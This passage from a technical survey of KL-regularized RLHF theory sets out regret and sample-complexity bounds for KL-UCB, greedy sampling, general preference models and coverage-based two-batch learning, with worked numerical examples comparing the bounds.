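The square follows from the Gibbs form in a few lines. Fix a prompt and let Δ(a) = R̂(a) − R\*(a) be the error in the reward of response a. Move gradually from the true reward to the learned one along R_s = R\* + sΔ, with s going from 0 to 1, and let p_s be the Gibbs policy of R_s. At s = 0 this is π\*, and at s = 1 it is π̂. Let m(s) and V(s) be the mean and the variance of Δ over responses drawn from p_s, and let A(s) be the logarithm of the normalizer Z for R_s. Differentiating the sum that defines Z gives

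A′(s) = η · m(s) and A″(s) = η² · V(s).

The Gibbs formula also gives log(p_s/π\*) = ηsΔ − A(s) + A(0). Averaging this over p_s yields

KL(p_s‖π\*) = s · A′(s) − A(s) + A(0).

The derivative of the right side is s · A″(s), because the two A′ terms cancel. The first section showed that the gap of p_s is KL(p_s‖π\*)/η, so its derivative is η · s · V(s). Integrating from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = η · ∫ s · V(s) ds.

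The weights s integrate to 1/2, so the gap is η/2 times a weighted average of the variance of the error along the path. In the example, η/2 times the variance is 0.0067 at π\* and 0.0052 at π̂, and the true gap of 0.0057 lies between them. Zhao and colleagues use the mean value theorem in place of the integral and drop the squared mean from the variance. Their lemma says that, for some policy p_s on the path,

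J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ η · E_p_s[Δ²].

The variance of Δ under a policy is half the expected squared difference between Δ(a) and Δ(a′), where a and a′ are drawn independently from that policy. So for small errors, the gap is η/4 times the mean squared error in the reward difference between a and a′. A duel between two samples from the same policy measures this reward difference.

To get a sample complexity from the lemma, suppose the learner chooses among N candidate reward functions. After n samples, its mean squared error is of order (log N)/n, so the gap is of order η · (log N)/n, and reaching a gap of ε takes about η · (log N)/ε samples. Halving the gap takes twice as much data, compared with four times as much under the older bound.

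The lemma averages the squared error over a policy somewhere on the path, but the learner has no samples from that policy. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues dealt with this problem by assuming that π0 covers the responses well and collecting a first batch from π0. A later section describes this approach.

### KL-UCB

The 2025 paper replaces the coverage assumption with optimism. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, adapts the classical upper confidence bound (UCB) method, in which a learner scores each option by the highest value that the data still allow. In every round the learner does the following:

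1. Receive a prompt, draw one response from the current policy π_t, and observe its reward plus some random noise.
2. Fit a reward function R̂ to all the observed rewards by least squares.
3. Compute for every response a bonus b = min(1, β·U), where U is the uncertainty about that response.
4. Use the Gibbs policy of R̂ + b in the next round.

The uncertainty U generalizes the elliptical term of the previous section. It is the largest value, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of the pair's disagreement about the new response divided by √(λ + S). Here S is the sum of the pair's squared disagreements about all past responses, and λ is a small constant. The factor β, with β² = 16 · log(NT/δ), makes the bonus b large enough that with high probability R̂ + b is at least the true reward for every response in every round.

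This optimism removes the unknown policy on the path. Let Δ = R̂ + b − R\* now be the error of the optimistic estimate. The mean value theorem bounds the gap by η · s · E_p_s[Δ²] for some s, and the derivative of s · E_p_s[Δ²] with respect to s is

E_p_s[Δ²] + η · s · Cov_p_s(Δ², Δ).

When Δ is nowhere negative, Δ² and Δ rise and fall together, so their covariance is at least zero and the whole expression increases with s. Its largest value is at s = 1, where p_s is the policy that the learner actually samples from. This gives

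J(π\*) − J(π_t) ≤ η · E_π_t[(R̂ + b − R\*)²].

An underestimate can break this inequality. If η = 10 in the three-response example and the learner thinks the third response has reward 0 when its true reward is 1, the learned policy gives that response only 0.13% of the time. Then η times the mean squared error under the learned policy is 0.013, but the true gap is 0.34, about 26 times as large. The learner almost never gives the response it is wrong about, so its samples contain little evidence of the mistake. If it overestimates a response, it gives that response more often and corrects the estimate.

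The rest of the proof adds up bonuses. With high probability the optimistic error is between 0 and 2b, so the gap in each round is at most 4η times the average of b² over π_t. Zhao and colleagues define the eluder dimension d as the largest value that the sum of min(1, U²) over T rounds can take, whatever the sequence of prompts and responses. For linear rewards it is about the number of features times log T. The squared bonuses therefore sum to at most β²·d, and the regret is of order

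η · d · log(NT/δ).

The older analysis of the same algorithm sums the bonuses without squaring them. By Cauchy–Schwarz, that sum is at most √(T × the sum of squared bonuses), which gives the √T in the regret bound. If the bonus shrinks as 1/√t, the bonuses sum to 198 after 10,000 rounds and 1,998 after a million, while their squares sum to 9.8 and 14.4.

The constants are large. Tracking them through the proof gives a regret bound of 64 · η · d · log(NT/δ). For rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that always plays π0 has regret at most η/8 per round, so the bound improves on this only when T exceeds 512 · d · log(NT/δ). With d = 10, a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, this takes about 150,000 rounds. This number does not depend on η, because the bound and the η/8 are both proportional to η.

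The proof also covers in a single line the step from sampled to expected uncertainties. The eluder dimension bounds the sum of squared uncertainties of the responses the learner drew, whereas the regret contains their expected values under π_t. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work this step out for a simpler problem in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. The standard tool, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, would add an error of order √T and destroy the logarithmic rate. They instead use an inequality that depends on the variance of the fluctuations, and apply it separately at each of about log T possible sizes of the expected sum. The error is then the square root of that sum, which is too small to affect the rate.

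KL-UCB also has a version for decisions that take H steps, each with its own penalty, as when every token of a response counts as an action. Zhao and colleagues prove its regret bound by replacing the learned policy with the best one a step at a time, which reduces each step to a bandit problem like the one above. The regret stays logarithmic in T but grows by a factor of H², which is 10,000 for 100 steps, and d becomes the sum of the eluder dimensions of all H steps. The proof also assumes that the class of value functions is closed under the update that works backward from the last step to the first, which is a stronger condition than realizability.

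### Observed rewards and comparisons

The KL-UCB theorem assumes the learner observes a reward for each response. This fits training on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and return 0 or 1, but it does not fit RLHF. In a remark, Zhao and colleagues say their results "can be readily extended to the preference feedback" with techniques from dueling bandits, but they give no theorem or proof for that case.

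The extension weakens the guarantee in a way that their theorem does not show. The 2024 paper's result under the coverage assumption covers comparisons, but its sample complexity contains the factor e^B from the previous section, so Li and Yan's conjecture still stands. Wu and colleagues have since proved a logarithmic regret bound for comparisons, with a constant that grows exponentially with η. Their proof, which the next section follows, does not use optimism.

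### How few comparisons could suffice

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than η/ε. For any ε below 1/256 and any η above 4, and for any algorithm, there is a problem with Bradley–Terry comparisons in which reaching a gap of ε takes at least on the order of

min(η · log N/ε, log N/ε²) comparisons.

The hard problem has M equally likely prompts with two responses each. One response has reward c and the other has reward 0, and the better response varies across prompts without any pattern. There are 2^M candidate reward functions, so log N is proportional to M, and the learner has to find the better response to each prompt separately.

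The better response wins a fraction of about 1/2 + c/4 of its duels, so identifying it takes on the order of 1/c² duels for each prompt. Suppose that π0 gives both responses equally often. A learner that cannot tell them apart does best to leave the probabilities at one half, and its gap on that prompt is then

(1/η) · log cosh(ηc/2).

When ηc is small, the gap is about ηc²/8. A gap of ε then corresponds to c² = 8ε/η, so finding the better response takes on the order of η/ε duels per prompt. When ηc is large, the gap is about c/2, as it would be without a penalty, and finding the better response takes on the order of 1/ε² duels. The boundary between the two cases is at ε of about 1/η.

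The fast rate therefore helps little when the penalty is weak. At η = 10 and ε = 0.001, η/ε is 10,000 and 1/ε² is a million, a difference of a factor of 100. At η = 100, the weak end of the range that Li and Yan report for InstructGPT, and ε = 0.003, η/ε is about 33,000 and 1/ε² is about 111,000, a difference of only a factor of about three.

The lower bound matches the 2024 upper bound in its dependence on ε, η and log N when ε is small, but it does not determine the constants. The parallel proof for observed rewards gives an explicit constant of 1/2048, which yields a bound of about five samples per prompt at η = 10 and ε = 0.001. All rewards in the hard problem are also below 1/4, so the result does not show whether the factor e^B is necessary.

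### Two regimes of the penalty

The theorems above hold for general reward classes, but their upper and lower bounds on regret do not quite match. Ji and colleagues obtain nearly matching bounds for the simplest case, a multi-armed bandit, which has K responses and no prompts. The learner observes noisy rewards whose true values lie between 0 and 1. For each response, their version of KL-UCB takes the average observed reward, adds a bonus of √(2·log(TK/δ)/n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried that response, and clips the sum to between 0 and 1. It then uses the Gibbs policy for these clipped estimates.

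When η is below √(T/K), the upper bound on regret is of order η·K·log²T. Above that, it is of order √(K·T·log T), which does not depend on η. Both bounds omit logarithmic factors in K and 1/δ. The lower bounds are of order η·K·log(T/(η²K)) in the first regime and √(KT) in the second, up to a factor of log K near the boundary. The general KL-UCB theorem would give η·K²·log²T for this problem, because both the eluder dimension and log N grow with K. This is larger than the first upper bound by a factor of K, the number of responses.

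The two-response calculation gives the location of the boundary. After T rounds the learner has tried each response about T/K times, so it cannot reliably detect reward differences much smaller than c = √(K/T). If ηc is large, overlooking such a difference adds about c to the regret per round, for a total of about c·T = √(KT). If ηc is small, it adds about ηc² per round, for a total of about ηc²·T = ηK. The boundary is at ηc = 1, or η = √(T/K).

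With 100 responses and η = 10, the boundary is at 10,000 rounds, when the learner has tried each response 100 times on average. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both formulas give a regret of 1,000 at that point. After a million rounds, the lower bound for the penalized problem is 1,000 · log(100), or about 4,600, while the √(KT) formula gives 10,000. The proven upper bound for strong penalties has a larger power of log T than the other upper bound, so it becomes the smaller of the two only after more than 50 million rounds.

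The lower bound for strong penalties required a new construction. The classical one hides a single good response among K, and the learner incurs regret when it fails to find it. Under a strong penalty and a uniform π0, the best policy gives every response probability close to 1/K, so misjudging one response adds only about ηc²/K to the regret per round, and the argument yields a regret of order η. Ji and colleagues let half of the responses differ, each with a reward slightly above or slightly below 1/2. The learner then has to estimate all of them, and the combined regret from its mistakes recovers the missing factor of K.

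After t rounds, the reward difference that is hardest for the learner is √(K/t), so a fixed set of rewards is hard only around one particular time. To get the logarithm in the lower bound, Ji and colleagues draw the rewards at random from a continuous interval, which contains pairs of values that are hard to tell apart at every time scale. The expected gap in round t is then at least of order ηK/t, and summing it from t = η²K to T gives ηK·log(T/(η²K)). The upper bound is larger by a factor of log T, which they suspect arises because the upper bound must hold with high probability and not just on average.

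Their simulation uses four responses with rewards Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy and a million rounds. They run KL-UCB for η of 5, 20, 100, 500 and infinity, try many values of Δ, and keep the largest regret at each time to approximate the worst case. Without a penalty, the regret grows as √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, the growth slows over time, and it slows more for smaller η. This agrees with the theory, which places the transition at η²K rounds. That is 100 rounds for η = 5, 40,000 for η = 100, and a million, the end of the run, for η = 500. The simulation covers only one family of four-response problems with observed rewards, so it cannot show how long the transition takes with duels or with a language model's number of responses.

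For a general reward class, the KL penalty starts to help roughly when T exceeds η²·d·log N, the point at which the logarithmic bound η·d·log N falls below the ordinary bound √(d·T·log N). If d and log N are both 100, a modest size, this threshold is 1 million rounds at η = 10 and 25 million at η = 50. Llama 2 used about 2.9 million comparisons. A developer with a weak penalty may therefore finish training before the penalty helps, although this estimate compares two upper bounds for observed rewards and the true threshold could be different.

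### Reward without the penalty

All these rates are for regret in J, and Ji and colleagues note that an algorithm with a logarithmic rate may not have optimal regret in the ordinary sense, which counts only reward. In the three-response example at η = 2, a learner that has converged to the policy that maximizes J has no further regret in J, but it earns 0.59 less reward per round than it would by always giving the third response, or 5,900 less over 10,000 rounds.

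A developer who wants reward could weaken the penalty until the best policy for J earns nearly the highest reward. Let p be the probability that π0 gives to the best response. The policy that always gives that response has a penalty of log(1/p)/η. Since π\* has a J at least as high, its average reward is within log(1/p)/η of the maximum. Setting η = 2·log(1/p)/ε keeps this shortfall to at most ε/2. Substituting this η into the fast rate gives a sample complexity of order log(1/p)/ε², the same rate as without a penalty. For p = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, η would be about 600.

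Zhao and colleagues say their result matches what developers see in practice. They point out that Claude, at 52 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1, at 671 billion, improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning usually takes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because these models had already learned most of what they needed before reinforcement learning began, unlike a program that learns a game from scratch. The developers also did not measure improvement in J.

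## Proofs and simulations for greedy sampling

Every algorithm with a regret bound in the last two sections seeks out uncertain responses on purpose, through a bonus or through the choice of opponent. In October 2025 Wu and colleagues proved a logarithmic regret bound for an algorithm that does neither. They call it greedy sampling. In each round the learner does the following:

1. Draw one response from the current policy, which is π0 in the first round, and one from π0, and have the pair labelled.
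2. Refit the reward to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward in the next round.

The method is greedy because it takes the current estimate at face value. It still samples at random, since a Gibbs policy is random.

### How the penalty replaces the bonus

Without a penalty, a learner that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward can underrate a good response once and never try it again. The KL penalty keeps every Gibbs policy within a factor e^η of π0 for rewards between 0 and 1, so no estimate, however wrong, makes the learner permanently drop a response.

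In the previous section's example of an underestimate, the learner gives the third response too rarely to notice its mistake. Under greedy sampling the learner may well underestimate that response too, but π0 supplies it in 5% of duels. The response wins most of those duels, so the estimate recovers.

The proof for Bradley–Terry comparisons starts from the previous section's result that the gap is at most η times the mean squared reward error under some policy p_s, which lies between the best policy and the learned one. Wu and colleagues add a constant to the learned reward at each prompt so that its average error under π0 is zero, which leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. The error on a response a is then the average error in the reward difference between a and a response drawn from π0, and duels against π0 measure these differences.

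The learner samples only from its own policy π_t, not from p_s. Both policies assign each response a probability within a factor e^η of π0's, so p_s gives any response at most e^(2η) times as often as π_t does. Switching from π_t to p_s therefore raises the bound on the squared error by at most that factor. The rest of the proof follows the one for KL-UCB.

The theorem in the main text gives regret of order

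e^η · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate reward functions. The derivation in the appendix ends with a larger constant, 4η · e^(2η+1).

### Preferences without a reward

Wu and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for the general preference model. In this model, the probability P(x, a, a′) that a beats a′ can take any values that satisfy P(x, a, a′) + P(x, a′, a) = 1.

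Such a table can contain a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) brought this model into the KL-regularized theory in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, partly because Bradley–Terry reward models agree with held-out preference labels only about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, because if it held, even the true reward function would predict the winner only 73% of the time for responses whose rewards differ by 1.

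Their own experiment is more direct. From the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same data, they trained a reward model and a pairwise model, which reads both responses together and predicts the winner. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, the pairwise model was right 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. On the other three categories, the two were within two points. The gain may arise because mistakes are easier to spot when two solutions are side by side, so it does not establish that preferences contain cycles.

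Without a reward, "the best policy" needs a new definition. Ye and colleagues define it through a game between two players, who choose the policies π¹ and π²:

J(π¹, π²) = E[P(x, a¹, a²)] − (1/η) · KL(π¹‖π0) + (1/η) · KL(π²‖π0),

with a¹ drawn from π¹ and a² from π². The first player wants J to be high and the second wants it to be low, so each tries to win duels without moving far from π0. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π\* and neither gains by changing it. This policy satisfies

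π\*(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) · exp(η · P(x, a, π\*)),

where P(x, a, π\*) is the probability that a beats a response drawn from π\*. It is a Gibbs policy with the win rate against itself in place of the reward. Win rates always lie between 0 and 1, so the limit of e^η holds here without any assumption about the reward range. Under Bradley–Terry with a reward range of B, the limit is e^(ηB) instead. At η = 10 and B = 4.6, which a 99% win rate requires, that is about 10^20.

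The formula defines π\* in terms of itself and has no closed-form solution. Wu and colleagues plug a policy into the right side, compute the left side, and repeat with the result until the policy stops changing, which it did in their experiments.

The gap of a policy π is ½ minus the lowest value of J(π, π²) over all opponents π². The ½ is the equilibrium policy's score against itself. In the cycle above, if π0 answers A, B and C equally often, so does the equilibrium policy. A policy that always answers A then has a gap of 0.19 at η = 10, and the opponent that does best against it answers C 82% of the time.

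Ye and colleagues propose an algorithm similar to that of Xiong and colleagues, with the equilibrium of the fitted table as its main policy. After T ≈ 2d iterations with batches of 18T · log(2TN/δ)/ε² prompts, at least one main policy has a gap of at most ε. For d = 10, N = 1 million candidate tables, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the total is about 15 million comparisons.

Their theorem states a sample complexity of order 1/ε², which Wu and colleagues read as regret of order √T. The new bound improves this to log T, and in the main text it has the same factor e^η as the Bradley–Terry bound. In the appendix, the constant for general preferences is roughly 16η³ · e^(9η), because an error in the fitted table also changes which opponent looks strongest, and bounding that change requires using the e^η limit several more times.

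### The size of the constant

The term e^η · log T eventually falls below √T, but how soon depends on the constant e^η. At η = 10, ignoring all other constants, this takes about 3.4 × 10^11 comparisons, over 100,000 times as many as Llama 2 used.

The constant from the appendix makes it possible to repeat the stricter test from the previous section, which compared KL-UCB with keeping π0 forever. The table again assumes d = 10, a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05. The KL-UCB bound, which is for observed rewards, passed this test after about 150,000 rounds at any η.

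| η | e^η | Constant in the appendix, 4η · e^(2η+1) | Rounds until the bound beats keeping π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 190,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1,200 | 1.5 million |
| 5 | 148 | 1.2 million | 710 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 53 billion | 25 trillion |

At η = 1, the guarantee for greedy sampling is nearly as good as the one for optimism. At η = 10, it is vacuous for any training run a developer could afford. The bound is dozens of orders of magnitude larger at the values of 50 to 100 that Li and Yan report for InstructGPT.

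Greedy sampling could still perform well at η = 10. The proof multiplies the error by e^(2η) in every round, as if the learned policy were always as far as possible from the best one. If every learned reward is within 0.01 of the true one, then at η = 10, p_s gives any response at most 1.22 times as often as π_t does, but the proof still multiplies the error by 485 million. The exponential factor may therefore matter mostly in the early rounds and may not need to multiply log T. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary.

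Some exponential dependence on η appears unavoidable in the worst case. In the two-response example of Xie and colleagues, every label compares the bad response with itself until the good one is sampled, so all candidate rewards fit the labels equally well. If the learner settles on a candidate that does not favor the good response, greedy sampling needs about ½ · exp(η/8) rounds to sample it. The learner could break such ties in favor of unseen responses, but that would reintroduce optimism. At η = 10, exp(η/8) is only 3.5, so this example leaves a very wide range for the true constant.

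The bounds also don't show that updating the policy between rounds helps, if the aim is one good policy at the end. Wu and colleagues analyze a learner that draws both responses from π0 every time and fits the reward once. After n comparisons its gap is at most 6η · e^(2η+1) · log(N/δ)/n. The online bound on the average gap has nearly the same exponential and an extra factor of d. I would expect online learning to do better at large η, where π0 rarely gives the responses that matter, but the proof does not show this.

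### The simulations

Wu and colleagues compare greedy sampling with optimism on a small synthetic problem. Each prompt and response is a random list of five numbers between 0 and 1, and the six available responses stay fixed. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is linear in the products of prompt and response features, with 25 unknown weights. For general preferences, a table of 125 unknown weights determines the win rates. They use η = 1 and run each setting five times.

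Under Bradley–Terry, the optimistic learner adds an elliptical bonus like the one in the section on deliberate exploration, multiplied by 0.3 or 0.5. For general preferences, Wu and colleagues found that the method of Ye and colleagues required too much computation, so they use a tournament instead. The second response is the best of several drawn from the current policy, and they vary the number of competitors.

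In both settings the regret curves have nearly the same shape, and greedy sampling ends with slightly higher regret than optimism. Further runs at η = 2 and η = 3 also converge. The result fits the theory, but exploration should matter least at η = 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy at η = 1 gives every response at least 37% of its probability under π0, so with six responses the learner sees all of them often, regardless of its reward estimates. The simulated rewards may fall outside that range. They average about 3 when all weights and features are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the description includes no rescaling. Testing the exponential dependence on η would require a larger η and a good response that π0 rarely gives.

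### Fast rates for other penalties

The proofs so far depend on the formula for the Gibbs policy, which is specific to the KL penalty. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a polylogarithmic rate for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. Besides KL, these penalties include Shannon entropy and the chi-squared divergence, which other researchers use against reward hacking.

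They assume a particular form of general preferences. Each response has a known list φ of d features, and

P(a¹ beats a² given x) = σ(φ(x, a¹)ᵀ Θ φ(x, a²)),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix that changes sign when transposed. This property makes every response tie with itself, and it makes the two win rates of a pair add up to 1. It also allows cycles. Take d = 2, let the off-diagonal entries of Θ be 0.8 and −0.8, and give three responses feature vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. Each response then beats the next one 67% of the time, which is the cycle of A, B and C above.

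The learner estimates Θ and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game. Let g be the gap of this policy and u the typical size of the estimation error on its responses. Let D be the distance between the learned policy and the opponent that does best against it, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the KL penalty, the argument goes as follows:

1. In the estimated game, the learned policy scores at least ½ against every opponent. Its true shortfall g is therefore at most the error in the estimated win rate between it and its best opponent.
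2. Against a copy of itself, the learned policy wins exactly half the time under any Θ, so the estimated win rate has no error there. The error against another opponent is at most about D · u/4, where 1/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic curve.
3. Because of the penalty, J curves upward as the opponent's policy moves away from the best one. Copying the learned policy is therefore worse for the opponent by at least D²/(2η), and this difference in J is exactly g. Hence D is at most √(2ηg).

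Together these give g ≤ √(2ηg) · u/4, and solving for g gives g ≤ η · u²/8. A second-order term adds u²/4. As in the previous section, the gap is proportional to the square of the error. The argument works without a formula for the policy or a factor of e^η.

In the regret bound, the second response of each duel comes from a special exploration policy ρ instead of π0. Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has a ρ whose responses vary in every direction of feature space. Precisely, the average of φφᵀ under ρ must have no eigenvalue below a positive number C. Up to constants and a factor for the slope of the logistic curve, the regret is then at most the smaller of

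η · d⁴ · (log T)²/C and d² · √(T/C) · log T.

For η = 10, d = 10 and C = 1/10, the best possible value of C, the factor in front of (log T)² is a million, while e^(9η) in the bound of Wu and colleagues is about 10^39. But the polylogarithmic expression becomes smaller than the √T expression only after about 4 billion rounds. The √T expression still gives a bound as η goes to infinity, whereas the bound with e^(9η) becomes meaningless.

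Much of this improvement comes from assuming that ρ already samples the responses π0 rarely gives, which replaces exploration. In the two-response example, if each response has its own feature, the eigenvalues of the average of φφᵀ are the probabilities of the two responses. C is then 1/2 if ρ samples both equally often. If ρ is π0, C is exp(−η/8), and 1/C is exponential in η again.

Lee and colleagues argue that developers can approximate such a policy by sampling from several language models or at several temperatures. They also show how to find one with an overhead that does not grow with T if the prompts are varied enough. Different models produce more varied responses, but these are not guaranteed to cover all the directions that matter for the reward.

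They also analyze a learner that explores with ρ for a while, then estimates Θ only once. If Θ has rank at most 2r, the learner's regret is of order √(ηrT)/C². They recommend this method for high-dimensional features because d does not appear explicitly. However, C is at most 1/d, so the bound still grows at least as fast as d².

### Finding the best response

The policies in all these proofs have to match the best soft policy's probability for every response. A developer who uses the learned reward only to pick the top response doesn't need this much accuracy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures the reward a user loses when the system always gives the response with the highest learned reward, and calls this temperature-zero regret.

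In the three-response example at η = 2, a learner that underestimates the third reward by 0.2 has a gap of 0.0057 in J. Its temperature-zero regret is zero, however, because it still ranks the third response first, with an estimated reward of 0.8 against 0.5 and 0 for the others.

For greedy sampling under Bradley–Terry, Kang proves that the total expected temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long the run lasts. If the learner has only comparisons of responses from π0, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons instead of 1/ε. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Kang draws both responses in an online duel from the current policy.

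The proof assumes that for every candidate reward function and almost every prompt, one response is better than all others by at least a fixed margin Δ. A candidate that picks the wrong response must then differ from the true reward function by an amount bounded away from zero, so it predicts the labels measurably worse. Each round provides some evidence against such a candidate because every policy's probabilities stay within a fixed factor of π0's. The chance that the candidate still fits best after t rounds falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

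The margin is a strong assumption for language models. Two answers that differ by a comma have almost the same reward, so if one of them is the best answer, Δ can't be large. Kang describes the condition as a difference large enough for users to notice, which would require treating near-identical answers as one response. The margin must also hold for every reward function the learner considers, not just the true one. This excludes ordinary linear classes where the weights can vary continuously from favoring one response to favoring another.

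A constant bound can also be very large. The two-response example has a margin of 1, but at η = 100 the learner may wait about 135,000 rounds for the good response. Kang shows that the constants exist but does not compute them, so a developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many labels they need.

Temperature-zero regret also leaves out the KL penalty, so a learner can have no such regret and still be far from the goal of a developer who values variety for its own sake. If a developer wants only the top response, greedy sampling finds it sooner than logarithmic regret in J implies.

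## Proofs about coverage by the reference model

The bounds for greedy sampling contain e^η because their proofs allow for the worst reference policy possible under the KL penalty. A better π0 already produces a wide range of responses, and the learner can find out most of what it needs to know about the reward by comparing them. Theorists call this property coverage and measure it in three ways, which place very different requirements on π0.

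### Three measures of coverage

In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues use the data coverage coefficient D². It is the smallest number such that, for every prompt x, every response a that π0 can give, and every pair of candidate reward functions R and R′,

[R′(x, a) − R(x, a) − b(x)]² ≤ D² · V(R, R′).

V(R, R′) is the variance of R′ − R over responses from π0, averaged over prompts. The shift b(x) is needed because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt. If D² is small, two reward functions that nearly agree on the responses π0 usually gives must also nearly agree on the ones it rarely gives.

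For linear rewards, let Σ be the average covariance matrix of the features φ(x, a) over responses from π0, and let φ(x, π0) be their mean for prompt x. By Cauchy–Schwarz, D² is at most the maximum of ‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, π0)‖²_{Σ⁻¹} over prompts and responses. This is the squared elliptical uncertainty from the section on deliberate exploration, computed on data from π0. Its average over π0's responses is d, the number of features, so its maximum is at least d. Zhao and colleagues point out that some π0 achieves a D² of order d. With 100 features, a D² of about 100 therefore means that π0 varies its responses in every direction that affects the reward.

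The global policy ratio is the largest value of π(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all policies, prompts and responses. A policy can put all its probability on the response that π0 is least likely to give, so the ratio is one over the smallest probability π0 assigns to any response. In the three-response example from the first section, it is 1/0.05 = 20. For a language model with 10^470 possible responses, it is at least 10^470, which makes any bound containing it useless.

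*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) takes the same ratio only over policies whose average KL(π‖π0) is at most ρ. Zhao and colleagues set ρ = 2ηB, which is large enough to include every policy the learner could end up with. Song and colleagues note that this ratio is always finite but can be exponentially large. Suppose η = 10 and B = 1, so ρ = 20, and π0 gives some response with probability 10^−100. A policy that gives this response 8.8% of the time, and otherwise behaves like π0, has a KL of about 20. The ratio is then about 9 × 10^98, hardly better than the global one.

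The measure becomes useful when the proof needs it only for Gibbs policies, whose ratio is at most e^η, the bound given by Wu and colleagues. That bound is 22,000 in this case.

Neither D² nor the policy ratios bound the other. Suppose π0 gives an answer with a typo once in a billion tries, and every candidate reward function scores it the same as the clean answer. The global ratio is at least a billion, but the typo does not raise D². D² can also grow while the ratios stay fixed. In the three-response example, with no restriction on the rewards, D² is 6. With a thousand equally likely prompts of this kind and unrelated rewards, D² rises to 6,000 because the learner has to learn the rewards for each prompt separately, while the ratios stay at 20. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*,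 note that the two kinds of measure remain incomparable even if π0 has to cover only the best policy.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO on a fixed set of comparisons can fail unless the global ratio is bounded, whereas a bounded KL-ball ratio is enough for a learner that fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning with the KL penalty. The DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so without shared parameters it does not stop the policy from giving high probability to a response that never appears there, and the policy's KL from π0 can even be infinite. Reinforcement learning computes the penalty on the policy's own samples, so it penalizes such a response as soon as the policy starts producing it. Song and colleagues call the reinforcement learning method online, but it is offline in this report's terminology because it collects no new labels.

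### Two batches of comparisons

Zhao and colleagues use coverage to replace exploration. Their algorithm asks for labels only twice:

1. For each of m prompts, draw two responses from π0 and have the pair labelled.
2. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood and compute its Gibbs policy, the intermediate policy.
3. For each of n new prompts, draw two responses from the intermediate policy and have the pair labelled.
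4. Refit the reward to all m + n comparisons and return its Gibbs policy.

The returned policy has a gap of order ε with high probability if, up to constants,

m = η²D² · e^B · log(N/δ) and n = (η/ε) · e^B · log(N/δ),

where N is again the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient appears only in m and the target accuracy only in n, so the cost of coverage adds to the cost of accuracy and does not multiply it.

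The first batch only has to make the reward estimate roughly right everywhere. After m comparisons, the mean squared error under π0 is of order e^B · log(N/δ)/m. By the definition of D², the squared error on any single response is at most D² times that, up to a shift that depends on the prompt. With the m given above, the error is therefore at most 1/η on every response. The refit in step 4 keeps the first batch so that the final estimate also has this property.

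An error of 1/η is small enough because the Gibbs formula multiplies rewards by η. The earlier result on logarithmic regret bounds the gap by η times the mean squared error under some policy p_s between the best policy and the learned one. The reward function behind p_s and the first estimate are each within 1/η of the truth, so they differ by at most 2/η. The weights exp(ηR) and the normalizers then each differ by a factor of at most e², so p_s gives any response at most e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the intermediate policy does.

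The second batch is sampled from the intermediate policy, so it measures the error on almost the same distribution as the one in the bound on the gap. Its mean squared error is of order e^B · log(N/δ)/n, and reaching a gap of ε requires n of order η/ε. Since 55 is a constant, the order of n no longer depends on coverage.

A learner that draws all its comparisons from π0 has to convert its error under π0 into an error under p_s at full precision. The conversion factor is D², so the learner needs on the order of ηD²/ε comparisons. The table gives the values of these formulas for η = 10 and D² = 100, without the constants and the common factor e^B · log(N/δ).

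| Target gap ε | First batch, η²D² | Second batch, η/ε | Both batches | Only π0, ηD²/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 10 million |

At ε = 0.01, coverage accounts for 10,000 of the 11,000 comparisons. It remains the larger part until ε falls below 1/(ηD²), which is 0.001 here. The second batch saves comparisons only when ε is below 1/η, because the first batch is already accurate enough for larger ε.

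The omitted factor is about 46 for B = 1, a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, so 11,000 becomes 500,000. The first batch grows with η², so a weak penalty makes it large. At η = 50, with the same D² and ε, the total is about 12 million comparisons, more than eight times the 1.4 million that the Llama 2 team collected itself.

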